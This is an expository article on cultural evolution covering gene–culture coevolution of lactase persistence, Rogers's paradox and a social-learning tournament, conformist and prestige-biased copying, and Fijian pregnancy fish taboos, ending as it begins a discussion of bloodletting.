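# Cultural evolution and the transmission of norms and values

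## Genes and culture as two lines of inheritance

Cultural evolution is the process by which beliefs, skills, norms and values change as people learn them from one another. The term also refers to the study of that process, which draws researchers from anthropology, biology, economics, psychology and other disciplines. They start from the observation that people inherit genes from two parents at conception and information from many people over a lifetime. They study the inheritance of culture with methods that biologists first developed to study the inheritance of genes.

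In this literature, culture means information that affects behaviour and that people acquire from others through teaching, imitation, language or other social learning. By this definition, the knowledge of how to make a clay pot is culture, but the pot itself is not. Something a person works out alone becomes culture only when someone else learns it from them. Cultural variants are competing beliefs, practices or norms on the same matter, such as burying or cremating the dead.

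Some cultural variants are norms or values, while others, such as bread recipes, are neither. A social norm is a shared rule about what people ought to do, backed by other people's expectations and often by sanctions. A value is a more general standard of what is good or worth pursuing, such as honesty or piety, which a person applies to many different decisions. In some countries it is a norm for guests to take off their shoes at the door, and people might defend it by citing respect for the host, which is a value.

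A change in culture counts as evolution in the Darwinian sense when people differ in what they believe or do, learners come to resemble those they learn from, and some variants spread more than others. Suppose eighty households in a village store grain in pits and twenty in sealed jars. If jars keep out more damp, and young couples copy neighbours whose grain lasted the winter, most households may eventually use jars, even if nobody invents anything new or dies from using a pit. Deaths can have the same effect. If pit-using families starve more often, fewer children grow up learning about pits, which theorists call natural selection acting on culture.

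The modern theory of cultural evolution, unlike an older one, does not imply improvement. Nineteenth-century writers such as Herbert Spencer and Lewis Henry Morgan thought that all societies advance through the same stages. Morgan's *Ancient Society* (1877) listed seven, from "lower savagery" to civilization. The anthropologist Franz Boas and his students attacked such schemes as ethnocentric, and for decades afterwards most social scientists avoided the word evolution. Charles Darwin's own remarks on culture were closer to the present view. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he argued that languages branch and change as species do, with selection favouring some words and grammatical forms over others. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell applied similar reasoning to creative thought, which he described as "blind variation and selective retention". In 1976 Richard Dawkins proposed the meme,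 a cultural counterpart of the gene, which many later researchers in the field have rejected or heavily qualified.

Two books set out the mathematics of cultural inheritance. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza, a geneticist, and Marcus Feldman, a mathematical biologist, published *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* in 1981. They described the spread of a learned trait with equations much like those population geneticists use for a gene. Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, an ecologist, published *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* in 1985, which paid more attention to how learners choose whom and what to copy. Their approach is called dual inheritance theory, the view that two interacting inheritance systems, genes and culture, shape human behaviour.

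### How culture differs from genes

Genes and culture differ most obviously in how many people pass them on. A child gets its genes from two people, once. It may get its religion from its mother, its trade from an uncle and its slang from the children next door, and it can drop any of them later. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman called learning from one's parents vertical transmission, and this is the only kind that follows the path genes take. They called learning from other adults of the parents' generation oblique transmission, and learning from one's peers horizontal transmission.

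A cultural trait learned outside the family can spread without its holders having children. A preference for small families, for example, can spread through schools, friends and newspapers, while a gene that led people to have fewer children would become rarer.

Learners also pass on what they have changed. A smith cannot pass on to his daughter the strength he built at the forge, but he can teach her a better way he has found to harden a blade. People can also seek improvements on purpose by experimenting, comparing, borrowing from foreigners and sometimes legislating, whereas mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs. The role of deliberate choice shouldn't be overstated, though, since people often adopt practices with little idea of why they work, or whether they do.

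Culture can also spread much faster than genes, especially through horizontal transmission. If everyone who knows a trick teaches it to one new person each month, about a thousand people will know it ten months after its invention, while a gene can spread only from one generation to the next. Critics cite these differences as reasons to doubt the whole analogy between genes and culture. Its defenders reply that models of cultural change can include each difference, and that the field's founders included them from the start.

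People copy selectively. A transmission bias is any regular tendency to acquire some cultural variants rather than others, and these biases are of three kinds. Content biases favour a variant because of its own features, as when a disgusting story spreads further than a dull one. Frequency biases depend on how common a variant is, as when newcomers adopt whatever most people around them do. Model biases depend on who holds the variant, as when apprentices imitate the most successful hunter or the person everyone else defers to.

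### Milk and the lactase gene

Genes and culture can also affect each other through gene–culture coevolution, for which milk drinking is the standard example. A cultural practice can change natural selection on genes, and genes can affect which cultural practices spread.

Milk contains lactose, a sugar that the gut cannot absorb whole. Lactase, an enzyme made in the small intestine, splits it into two simpler sugars, glucose and galactose. In most humans, as in other mammals, lactase production falls around the age of weaning. Lactose from any milk drunk after that passes into the colon, where bacteria ferment it, often causing cramps, bloating and diarrhoea. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* estimates that roughly a third of living people can drink milk throughout life without such trouble, a trait biologists call lactase persistence.

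In Europeans, lactase persistence comes mainly from a single changed letter of DNA, a C that has become a T, about 14,000 letters away from the lactase gene. According to *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele (T-13910)*, a study of medieval skeletons, the T prevents the gene's usual shutdown after weaning, and one copy, from either parent, is enough. Herding peoples in Africa and the Middle East have different mutations in the same stretch of DNA. Kerdoncuff, Marohn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, cite genetic evidence that the main European and African variants arose independently and that each then spread under strong selection. That repetition is probably the best single reason to think that herding played a part.

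In the usual account, farmers began to keep animals for milk. A mutation that lets adults digest lactose had been useless to hunter-gatherers, but it now gave its carriers extra calories, clean fluid and perhaps calcium, so they had more children. As carriers became more common, dairying benefited more people, people relied on it more, and selection for the mutation grew stronger.

Fat that soaked into unglazed pots allows a check on this story, because its carbon isotopes distinguish the milk fat of cattle, sheep and goats from other animal fats. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed et al., 2022) compiles 6,899 animal-fat residues from 554 sites in Europe and southwest Asia, dating from roughly 7000 BC to AD 1500. Milk use was widespread from the first farmers onward rather than growing from a small start, though it rose and fell by region. It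 was intensive early on in the Balkans, high in southern Britain as soon as farming arrived there, lower in central Europe, and nearly absent from pots in Greece, where people may have used other containers.

Ancient DNA indicates that most, and perhaps all, of Europe's early farmers lacked the persistence variant. The oldest known carrier lived around 4700–4600 BC, and the variant reached appreciable frequencies only by about 2000 BC. Europeans therefore used milk for several thousand years when hardly any adults among them could digest lactose. Fermentation lowers milk's lactose content, so it may have served as a cultural remedy long before the genetic one.

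Some of this delay is plain arithmetic. Suppose that for every copy the ordinary version of the gene leaves in the next generation, the persistence variant leaves 1.015. That advantage, written s = 0.015, sits inside the range of 1.1% to 1.7% per generation that Evershed and colleagues estimate for their ancient sample as a whole. If p is the variant's share of all copies, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by the same factor each generation, so that after t generations

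p(t) / (1 − p(t)) = [p(0) / (1 − p(0))] × (1 + s)^t

The calculation starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and assumes a generation of 28 years. The table also shows an advantage of 3%, which is within the wider range estimated for the British Isles.

| Generations | Years | Frequency with s = 1.5% | Frequency with s = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 2,800 | 4.3% | 16.3% |
| 200 | 5,600 | 16.6% | 78.9% |
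| 300 | 8,400 | 46.8% | 98.6% |

The curve is S-shaped. When the variant is at 1%, a generation of selection adds only 0.015 of a percentage point, because so few people carry it; at 50%, the same advantage adds nearly 0.4 of a point. At the rate in the slower column, a study of DNA from a few dozen skeletons could easily miss the variant for the first three thousand years. So the gap between the first milk pots and the time when persistence became common does not by itself prove that selection began late. The formula also leaves out migrations, which moved the variant around. Persistence is dominant, which slows the last part of the climb. Once the variant is common, most remaining copies of the old version are in people who also have one persistence copy and digest milk well.

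The habit of consuming milk can spread faster than the genetic trait that lets adults digest lactose. In China, where most adults do not have the trait, milk consumption has risen more than 25-fold in five decades, less than two generations.

A different test does more damage to the usual account. If the food value of milk drove selection, the variant should have risen fastest where and when people used the most milk. Evershed and colleagues built a model in which the strength of selection varied with the share of potsherds containing milk fat, and checked by simulation that it could detect a link if one existed. The model explained the ancient DNA no better than one with constant selection across all places and times.

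The study also used data on living people from the UK Biobank, a health database of about 500,000 volunteers. Among about 330,000 white British participants, 92% of those without the lactase persistence variant drank ordinary cow's milk, compared with 93% of those with it. Carriers did not live longer, have more children or have denser bones. This suggests that whatever made the variant valuable in 3000 BC has largely gone. It cannot show that the variant was worthless then, because the participants are well fed and have clean water and doctors.

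The researchers propose two possible mechanisms of selection. In the crisis mechanism, people who have run out of other food during a famine fall back on fresh milk, and the diarrhoea it can cause, a minor problem for a healthy adult, can kill a starving one. In the chronic mechanism, gut infections became more common as settlements grew denser and people lived closer to animals, and consuming lactose during an infection made the loss of fluid more dangerous. The researchers used swings in population size as a proxy for famine and settlement density as a proxy for disease, reconstructing both from more than 110,000 radiocarbon dates. The ancient DNA data were 689 times more probable under the model with population swings than under constant selection, and 284 times more probable under the model with settlement density.

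Those ratios are large, but they measure how much better one model fits than another, and the stand-ins are indirect because nobody has counted famine deaths by genotype. In the same analysis, a model using sunlight also fit better than one with constant selection, which gives some support to the older idea that milk made up for a lack of vitamin D in the dim north. But sunlight varies with latitude, as do many other things, including the routes by which people and their genes moved.

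Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature of prehistoric Europeans*, matched DNA to thigh-bone length in 659 ancient individuals and found that the lactase persistence variant was associated with greater height, by 0.20 standard deviations. The variant has no association with height today. This contrast fits the view that the variant mattered only in harsh conditions. It does not show which conditions, because children would grow taller whether they lost less food to diarrhoea or got more energy from milk.

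Irving-Pease and colleagues (2024), in *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, found signs of selection near the lactase gene thousands of years before the persistence variant appeared, so selection may first have favoured a different variant nearby. Kerdoncuff and colleagues suggest immune-related genes in the region as one possibility.

A study of about 8,000 genomes from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh found that in most groups the frequency of the lactase persistence variant simply follows the share of ancestry from Bronze Age herders of the Eurasian steppe. Selection isn't needed to explain this pattern, although the textbook account would predict selection in South Asia, the world's largest producer of dairy. The case for selection is strong in the sample's two herding peoples, who carry the variant far more often than their steppe ancestry would predict. Its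 frequency was 61% among the Toda of southern India and 67.5% among the Gujjar of Pakistan, against less than 5% in South India generally.

Elsewhere, people have relied on milk without evolving lactase persistence. Most herders in Central Asia lack the trait, and Callaway (2022), in *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, reports an archaeologist's hope that the European findings will push colleagues to explain why lactose tolerance has never been common on the Mongolian steppe, where dairying is widespread. Dairying seems to be necessary but not sufficient for selection on this trait.

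### Other genes since farming

Researchers have only recently had enough ancient DNA to study whether farming and settled life changed selection on many genes besides the well-known example of lactase.

The gene FUT2 is a similar case. It helps put certain sugars on the gut lining, and common stomach viruses use those sugars to enter cells. Nordgren, Ågren and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Selection of a Virus-Protective FUT2 Variant Following the Transition to Agriculture*, tracked a broken version of the gene through 4,343 ancient European genomes. It was almost absent before about 8,000 years ago, arrived with farmers from Anatolia, and had reached a frequency of 37% about two thousand years later. In the laboratory, gut tissue grown from a person with two broken copies resisted rotavirus strongly and norovirus completely. The broken version also carries a somewhat higher risk of gallstones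 and duodenal ulcers.

Most of that rise came from migration, however, since the farmers brought the variant with them. The evidence for selection is a further rise from 31% to 39% over about 100 generations, which the researchers calculate would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats the 31% as exact, but it is an estimate from 30 early farmers with a confidence interval of 18% to 51%, so the true starting point could have been 39% already. In East Asia, a different protective variant of the same gene began to rise only about 2,000 years ago, some 6,000 years after farming started there, which is a surprisingly long delay if farming was the trigger.

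In a much larger survey, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), Akbari, Perry and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. For each of 9.7 million variants, they tested whether its frequency, expressed as log-odds, moved in one direction over time by more than shared ancestry would predict. This test uses the formula above, since taking logarithms turns the S-curve into a straight line whose slope depends on s. They found 479 regions of the genome under selection, including the lactase region, while the best earlier scan of this kind had found 21. Their method is also stricter. Of 38 regions that earlier studies had reported outside the main immune cluster, 20 failed to replicate, mostly because those studies had mistaken the mixing of populations for selection.

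Selection on variants that affect immunity, blood, the heart and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before. By then populations were larger, diets had changed and people lived closer to their animals. The timing suggests that these changes drove the selection but does not prove it. The main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, in which wheat gluten damages the gut, rose in frequency from almost nothing to about 20% in the past 4,000 years, long after wheat farming had reached Europe. The researchers suspect that it spread because it protected against some later infection. Dutchen (2026) notes in Harvard's summary of the work, *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution*, that it is not yet clear what made each of these genes advantageous in prehistoric settings.

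Even more caution is needed with sets of genes that predict complex traits. Akbari and colleagues report that variants now associated with lower body fat or more years of schooling became more common over the ten millennia. They add that schooling did not exist for most of that time, so selection must have acted on something else. They estimate that selection of this kind accounts for about 2% of the change in gene frequencies over the period, with migration, chance and fluctuating pressures accounting for the rest.

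## When and whom to copy: a computer tournament and Fijian fish taboos

The ability to learn from other people is a product of genetic evolution, but in 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying can spread without making anyone better off. This is surprising because copying seems so useful. *Model 18*, an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, gives the example of wild mushrooms, where eating the kinds that a healthy neighbour eats is safer than trying each kind in turn. On this reasoning, natural selection should have favoured copying, and copying should have made people better off.

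### Rogers's paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagined a species, the "snerdwump", whose environment has two possible states. The species has two behaviours, each suited to a different state. An animal's fitness, roughly its expected number of offspring, is w + b if its behaviour fits the environment and w − b if it doesn't. In each generation, the environment is reshuffled with probability u, after which the two states are equally likely.

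Some snerdwumps learn for themselves. They always find the right behaviour, but the effort uses up a fraction c of the benefit b, so their fitness is w + b(1 − c) whatever the others do. The rest copy a random member of the previous generation, which in the simplest version uses up none of the benefit.

The animal that a copier imitates may itself have copied, and so may the one before it, but every such chain leads back to an individual learner. If p is the share of copiers, the chance that the original learning happened exactly t generations ago is p^(t−1) × (1 − p). The chance of no reshuffle since then is (1 − u)^t. After a reshuffle the old behaviour is right only half the time, so its expected benefit is zero. Adding up all the possible values of t gives the fitness of a copier:

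w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / [1 − p(1 − u)]

The table takes w = b = 1, c = 0.4 and u = 0.1.

| Share of copiers | Fitness of copiers | Fitness of individual learners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0% | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| 83% | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 95% | 1.31 | 1.60 | 1.32 |

When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they imitate has learned firsthand, so they get information that is one generation old without the effort of learning it themselves. As copiers multiply, the chains of copying lengthen and the information becomes outdated. When copiers make up 83% of the population, they do as well as individual learners, and selection stops changing the mix. Average fitness is then 1.60, the same as before anyone copied. The population would do better with fewer copiers, but their share keeps rising as long as they out-reproduce the others, until the gain is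 gone.

This result became known as Rogers's paradox because it conflicts with the common belief that culture explains the ecological success of humans. Rogers shared that belief, so he concluded that his model must have left something out. He named four possible omissions: his copiers choose whom to copy at random, have no preference for useful behaviours, never improve what they copy, and don't consider how good their information is before deciding whether to copy.

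He also applied his model to the dispute over sociobiology, in which some scientists argued that natural selection must keep culture close to what serves reproduction. In the model, a population that relies heavily on copying can match its environment well only if the environment hardly ever changes. With 90% copiers and a correlation of 0.9 between behaviour and environment, the average time between changes would have to be 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years.

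### Copying with a check

Copying raises average fitness if copiers notice when it has failed. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, call an individual that copies first, and learns for itself only if the copied behaviour doesn't work, a critical social learner. Suppose a whole population did this, with the numbers above. The copied behaviour would be wrong only when the environment had switched, which happens in 5% of generations, and only then would individuals lose 0.4 in fitness by learning for themselves. Average fitness would be 2 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 1.98, compared with 1.60 for a population of individual learners.

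The calculation assumes that anyone can tell immediately and without effort that a behaviour has stopped working. That may be true of a fishing spot, but it is much less true of a way of treating illness or a rule about what to eat in pregnancy.

Other additions to the model help less than one might expect. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* gives Rogers's population an age structure and finds that the paradox remains, since culture raises fitness only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. When Rendell and colleagues placed 6,400 simulated individuals on a grid and let them copy only their neighbours, the problem sometimes got worse, because copying spread even while it pushed average fitness below that of a population without copying. Critical learners usually solved this too, although random copying still beat them under some conditions. A more recent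 model, *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning*, lets learners prefer to copy people who resemble them, and the paradox returns once copying is common enough.

### The tournament

Models of this kind compare only the few rules their makers thought of. To test many more, the biologist Luke Rendell and his colleagues offered €10,000 for the best computer program for deciding when to copy, much as Robert Axelrod had done for cooperation in the 1980s. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell 2010) reports the outcome.

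Each program controlled simulated individuals, or agents, in a world with 100 possible behaviours. Most of these paid little, a few paid a lot, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round an agent chose one of three moves:

- Innovate taught it a random behaviour it did not yet know, with the exact payoff.
- Observe taught it a behaviour that another agent was performing at that moment, with some error about both the behaviour and its payoff.
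- Exploit meant performing a behaviour it knew and collecting the payoff.

Only Exploit earned anything, so agents earned nothing in rounds they spent learning by either method. Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round, and agents with higher average earnings were more likely to leave offspring, which ran the same program. A program's score was its share of the population over the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation.

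The contest drew 104 entries. They first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed all together under a range of conditions. Two pupils from Westminster School in London took tenth place with whenTheGoingGetsToughGetScrounging. The winner, discountmachine, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, learned almost entirely by observing, as did the runner-up. Across all the entries, programs did better when copying made up more of their learning, and worse when they spent more time on learning of any kind.

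Discountmachine also kept track of how old its information was. It estimated what a remembered behaviour would pay now by the formula

expected payoff = w(1 − q)^i + m[1 − (1 − q)^i]

where w is the remembered payoff, i the number of rounds since the agent acquired it, q the estimated chance per round that a payoff changes, and m the average payoff of all behaviours. If a behaviour paid 20 ten rounds ago, the average is 5 and q is 0.05, the estimate is about 14. As the memory ages, the estimate slides towards 5, and at some point learning something new becomes the better bet.

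The organisers had not expected copying to do so well, especially since it took up a turn just as innovating did and often failed. In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves taught the agent no new behaviour, mostly because it already knew the one it saw. Copying won because agents generally performed the best behaviour they knew. If the average payoff is 10, then with the kind of payoff distribution the tournament used, the better of two random behaviours is worth 15 on average and the best of five nearly 23. An agent that copies others benefits from their choices without having to compare behaviours itself. When the organisers changed the simulation so that agents no longer selected their best behaviour to perform, copying did badly. When they rewrote discountmachine so that it could only innovate, it finished last of the ten.

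The free-riding that Rogers described still occurred. Programs that did well in the tournament tended to do poorly in a population made up only of their own kind, and the ten finalists earned less on average when they played together than some of the lower-ranked finalists earned alone. Pure copiers relied on others to find new behaviours, and in a population of their own they found them only through occasional copying errors. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* derives Rogers's paradox mathematically for a similar game in which each agent either always copies or never does. Economists have long predicted that people who can watch others experiment will experiment too little themselves, but according to *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, experiments with human groups have given mixed results.

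*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) reports on a second tournament with 51 entries, which Cownden and Lillicrap won again. This tournament added a fourth move, Refine, which let an agent improve a behaviour it already knew. Copying was again the most efficient way to learn. Refining generally did not benefit the agent that did it, although the population as a whole gained. Programs that refined only under certain conditions did best while behaviours were still improving, but simple copiers took over once behaviours had improved a great deal. This suggests one reason why a population with complex technology might contain many people who copy without understanding.

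The agents in the first tournament could not recognise one another, so they could not prefer copying successful, old or respected individuals. Researchers have most wanted to explain these preferences in human societies.

### Copying the majority and copying at random

One simple rule for choosing among cultural variants is to follow the majority. If eleven people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time. The rule becomes less reliable as more people adopt it, because they no longer judge independently. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* presents a model that addresses this problem, in which people prefer to listen to original opinions and benefit when others listen to them.

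In the narrow sense used in this field, conformist transmission means adopting the majority variant with a probability greater than its share of the population. Someone who sees 80% of people doing A is a conformist if they do A with a probability of 90%, but not if they do it with a probability of 80%.

Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book contains the standard formula. Each learner looks at three people chosen at random. If all three hold the same variant, the learner adopts it. If two of the three hold it, the learner adopts it with probability (2 + D)/3, where D measures the strength of conformity. Working through all the possible trios gives the variant's share in the next generation, p', from its present share, p:

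p' = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With p = 0.6 and D = 0.3, the added term is 0.3 × 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.0144, so the share rises from 60% to 61.4%. It passes 90% after thirteen generations. A variant that starts at 40% declines at the same pace, and one at exactly 50% stays there. Two villages that start slightly on either side of 50% can therefore end up with opposite customs. A new practice with few followers can't spread by conformity alone and needs some other advantage to get past 50%.

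If D is zero, the formula reduces to p' = p. This is neutral copying, in which people copy at random and popularity changes only by chance. When 1,000 learners copy at random from a population where 60% hold a variant, the share among the learners typically differs from 60% by about 1.5 percentage points, as much as the shift from conformity in the example. A researcher who watched one village for a generation therefore could not tell mild conformity from chance. With 100,000 learners, the typical difference falls to 0.15 points.

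Baby names are the usual example of neutral copying, since one name is hardly more useful than another. In 2003 Matthew Hahn and Alexander Bentley simulated parents who copy names at random and occasionally invent one. The results matched the popularity of American first names in the twentieth century, when a few names were very common and a great many were rare. The match suggests that parents copy at random but doesn't prove it, because other rules can produce similar distributions. In 2022 Mitchell Newberry and Joshua Plotkin measured how names grew or shrank from year to year and found that common names tended to decline and rare ones to grow, the opposite of what conformity would produce.

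The shape of an adoption curve is also weak evidence on its own. Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, noted that more than 3,000 studies of how new practices spread had produced S-shaped curves, and argued that biased copying, especially with a conformist component, explains them better than people weighing each innovation for themselves. But the lactase variant, which people cannot copy from their neighbours because it is genetic, also rises along an S-shaped curve.

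### Fish taboos on Yasawa Island

Prestige bias is a tendency to copy people to whom others defer. *Formalising prestige bias* distinguishes it from success bias, in which learners look directly at who gets good results. Prestige is an indirect cue, which is useful when results are hard to judge. A drawback of both biases is that learners don't know which of a person's habits matter. Henrich and Henrich, in *Adaptive Taboos*, imagine someone copying the best hunter in a camp, who makes good arrows, gets up early, likes carrots and prays before each hunt. It is safest for the learner to copy every habit that isn't too burdensome, including eating carrots and praying.

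Henrich and Henrich (2010) did the best-known field study of when and whom people copy, published as *The evolution of cultural adaptations*. They worked in three villages of 100 to 250 people on Yasawa Island, in north-west Fiji, where people live mainly on yams, cassava and reef fish. Some of the fish carry ciguatera, a toxin made by a microscopic organism that lives among seaweeds. Larger fish accumulate it by eating smaller ones. It causes diarrhoea and nerve symptoms such as tingling, which can last for months, and it can harm a foetus and pass to a baby in breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% had had fish poisoning at least once.

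Villagers regularly eat the risky species and prize moray eels and turtles, but pregnant women avoid them. When asked about a list of 17 foods, more than 87% of women reported pregnancy taboos on moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle, all of which can be toxic. When women listed taboos unprompted, most also named red snapper. They did not name the great majority of fish species, and no harmless food drew nearly as much agreement. The taboos on shark and turtle weakened sharply during breastfeeding. The researchers suggest that these two are less toxic and that nursing mothers need the calories, but they admit they thought of this explanation after seeing the data.

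To find out whether the taboos made a difference, they asked 75 women about their 269 pregnancies and all their cases of fish poisoning.

| Period of a woman's adult life | Poisonings per 100 women per year | Compared with the rest of adulthood |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0 | |
| Pregnant | 4.3 | 39% lower |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8 | 31% lower |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7 | 61% lower |

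The study's main estimates are that the taboos reduce fish poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding. The 30% figure corresponds to the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, which is the fairer comparison because many women feel sick in the first trimester and avoid all fish. The absolute effect is modest. The average woman spent 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding, so at these rates the taboos would spare about one woman in four a single poisoning over her lifetime.

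Henrich and Henrich caution that the comparison does not prove that the taboos caused the difference. Almost every woman observed the taboos, so there was no control group of women who ignored them. Women may eat differently in other ways while pregnant or nursing, though nursing mothers reported craving fish, which counts against the idea that they simply ate less of it. The figures also rely on memory, in some cases of events decades earlier.

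The researchers then asked 44 women how they had learned the taboos. Most named their mother, grandmother or mother-in-law. Almost a third mentioned elders outside the close family, and nearly a quarter mentioned *yalewa vuku*, or "wise women", whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine, birth and childcare. Fewer than 5% mentioned their own experience, and all of those had also learned from other people. When the team asked everyone over seven to name the wise women, 61 people received at least one nomination, but only three received more than 25, and one of those received 60. Older women received more nominations, as did women thought to know about medicinal plants.

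### How the taboo may have arisen

According to Henrich and Henrich, girls learn first from their families, who are nearby and have reason to help them. Later some women correct what they learned by consulting the people with the best reputations. If these people hold slightly safer beliefs on average, the population moves towards safer beliefs over the generations, and the occasional correction stops errors from piling up. Henrich and Henrich also consider two other routes to safer beliefs, both of which they think are weaker. Women might adjust the rules in the light of their own experience, but harm to foetuses and babies is rare and hard to trace to a particular meal. Families with better taboos might also raise more children.

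That last point is also a problem for their own explanation, because if women can't see the benefit, it is unclear why those who keep the best taboos would gain a reputation for wisdom. A very small advantage could still add up over many generations, as it does for genes, but nobody observed this on Yasawa. By the time of the study nearly everyone agreed on the taboos, and the theory predicts that people will then learn mostly from their families. The data fit that prediction but don't show how the agreement came about.

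The taboos are probably old. In the early 1930s an ethnographer at the opposite end of the Fijian archipelago recorded pregnancy taboos on sea turtles and moray eels under the same phrase that Yasawans use, *ika tava*, roughly "fish that must be sliced". The phrase may hint at another origin. A rule against big fish, or a custom of keeping prized foods for someone else, would protect women from ciguatera whatever the reason people first adopted it. The study did not test either possibility.

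Not every taboo on the list is useful. Between 13% and 37% of women avoided octopus, freshwater eel and other harmless foods in pregnancy. The researchers attribute the avoidance of freshwater eels to their resemblance to morays. Women who reported avoiding these eels also tended to disagree with their neighbours about other foods, as one would expect if they had received unclear advice. Octopus is hard to classify (44% of villagers called it a kind of fish and 39% some other kind of animal), and the researchers suspect that people distrust foods they cannot classify. In these cases, learners seem to have changed the rules, a process that some critics regard as more important than copying.

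Fish taboos elsewhere only partly support the Fijian explanation. *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* reports that pregnant Sikuani women in Colombia avoid large, carnivorous and sharp-toothed fish, and that they explain this by the spirits that protect aquatic animals. Such fish accumulate pesticides and heavy metals, so the rule may protect women now, but pesticides are too recent to have shaped a traditional taboo. Mothers in Indonesia's Komodo District also hand down fish taboos to their daughters, and *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* found that some of these keep nutritious fish from infants and young children. In the wet season, 32% of mothers ate fish when their child did not. A fair test of the explanation would have to start from a list of taboos drawn up without regard to their effects,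 because anyone who looks only for taboos that work will find some.

### Tests of prestige and conformity

In a second Yasawa study, *On the nature of cultural transmission networks*, Henrich and Broesch (2011) asked villagers whom they would go to for advice on fishing, growing yams and using medicinal plants. Two years earlier, they had asked who was best at each. People tended to name those they considered successful, and those seen as successful in one field were more likely to be named as advisers in another. Sex, age and living nearby also affected whom people named. Reputations for fishing were accurate. The villagers' ranking of fishermen correlated at 0.84 with fishing efficiency, measured from more than 1,700 fish caught over six years.

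Henrich and Broesch stress that their question did not record actual learning. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* interprets the result as evidence that people copy those they perceive as successful, whether or not they are. A separate field study, *Prestige and homophily predict network structure for social learning*, also found that prestige and similarity between learner and teacher predicted who learned about medicinal plants from whom. Older research on the spread of innovations, which *Dual Inheritance Theory* draws on, similarly found that well-respected people of high local status, known as opinion leaders, strongly influence which new practices their neighbours take up.

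Laboratory results give less support to the idea that people are keen copiers. In an online quiz of 100 questions, *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* found that 155 of 225 participants copied on fewer than ten questions, and 68 of those never copied. Among players who had some information about who was doing well, copying went with higher scores, so most of them would probably have scored higher by copying more. Still, 16 of the 20 groups with such information had a favourite whom others copied more than ten times. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that several independent laboratories have found people copying less than would have benefited them. It also found more copying in China, so it is risky to generalise from Western volunteers to the whole species.

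The evidence is thinner for conformity in the strict sense, which means adopting the majority view more often than its share would predict. Many experiments show that people yield to a majority, but that alone does not show conformity of this kind. *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, a test in an everyday setting, found that people followed the majority only weakly or in proportion to its size. The rapid spread of one variant is not good evidence of conformity either. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* analyses contests in which half of the entries were nearly identical to the current leader's code, and only 3.8% had new code in at least half of their lines. The leading design became common very quickly, as conformity would predict, but contestants copied it because it scored best.

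In their review *Social Learning Strategies* (2018), Kendal, Boogert and colleagues concluded that people and other animals copy selectively, but that their rules for copying change with age, experience and circumstances, and one individual may use several. They also warned that a pattern across a population need not reflect the strategies of the individuals in it, so a trend that looks conformist does not imply that individuals learn by conforming.

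There is also growing doubt that these biases are separate evolved rules. Since the 1980s researchers have described at least 26 social learning strategies, such as copying the majority or copying the successful. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that one general process explains key parts of this list, in which people learn from experience which features of others' behaviour have been associated with good results and give those features more weight. If that is right, people who grow up where prestigious elders give bad advice should learn to ignore prestige, and the bias would vary from place to place with the quality of local experts.

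## Bloodletting and the dispute over how ideas persist

Bloodletting is drawing blood from people to cure or prevent illness. European doctors relied on it for more than two thousand years, prescribing it for asthma, cholera, gout, pneumonia and nosebleeds. In 1799 George Washington's doctors took about 3.75 litres from him within ten hours as he lay dying of a throat infection. In the 1830s the French physician Pierre Louis showed that bleeding did nothing for pneumonia and various fevers. Modern doctors still use it for a few conditions, such as haemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron. For nearly everything else it is useless and sometimes dangerous, yet healers on every inhabited continent have practised it.

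Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, considered three explanations for the spread of bloodletting. It might have worked, prestigious people such as the ancient physicians might have persuaded everyone else, or something about the human mind might make the treatment attractive wherever people hear of it. To choose between these, they searched eHRAF, an online archive of ethnographies, and found therapeutic bloodletting in 60 cultures. Related peoples may have inherited the practice from a single source, which would inflate that count, so they also checked a sample of 60 cultures, each from a different cultural area, and found that 15 practised it.

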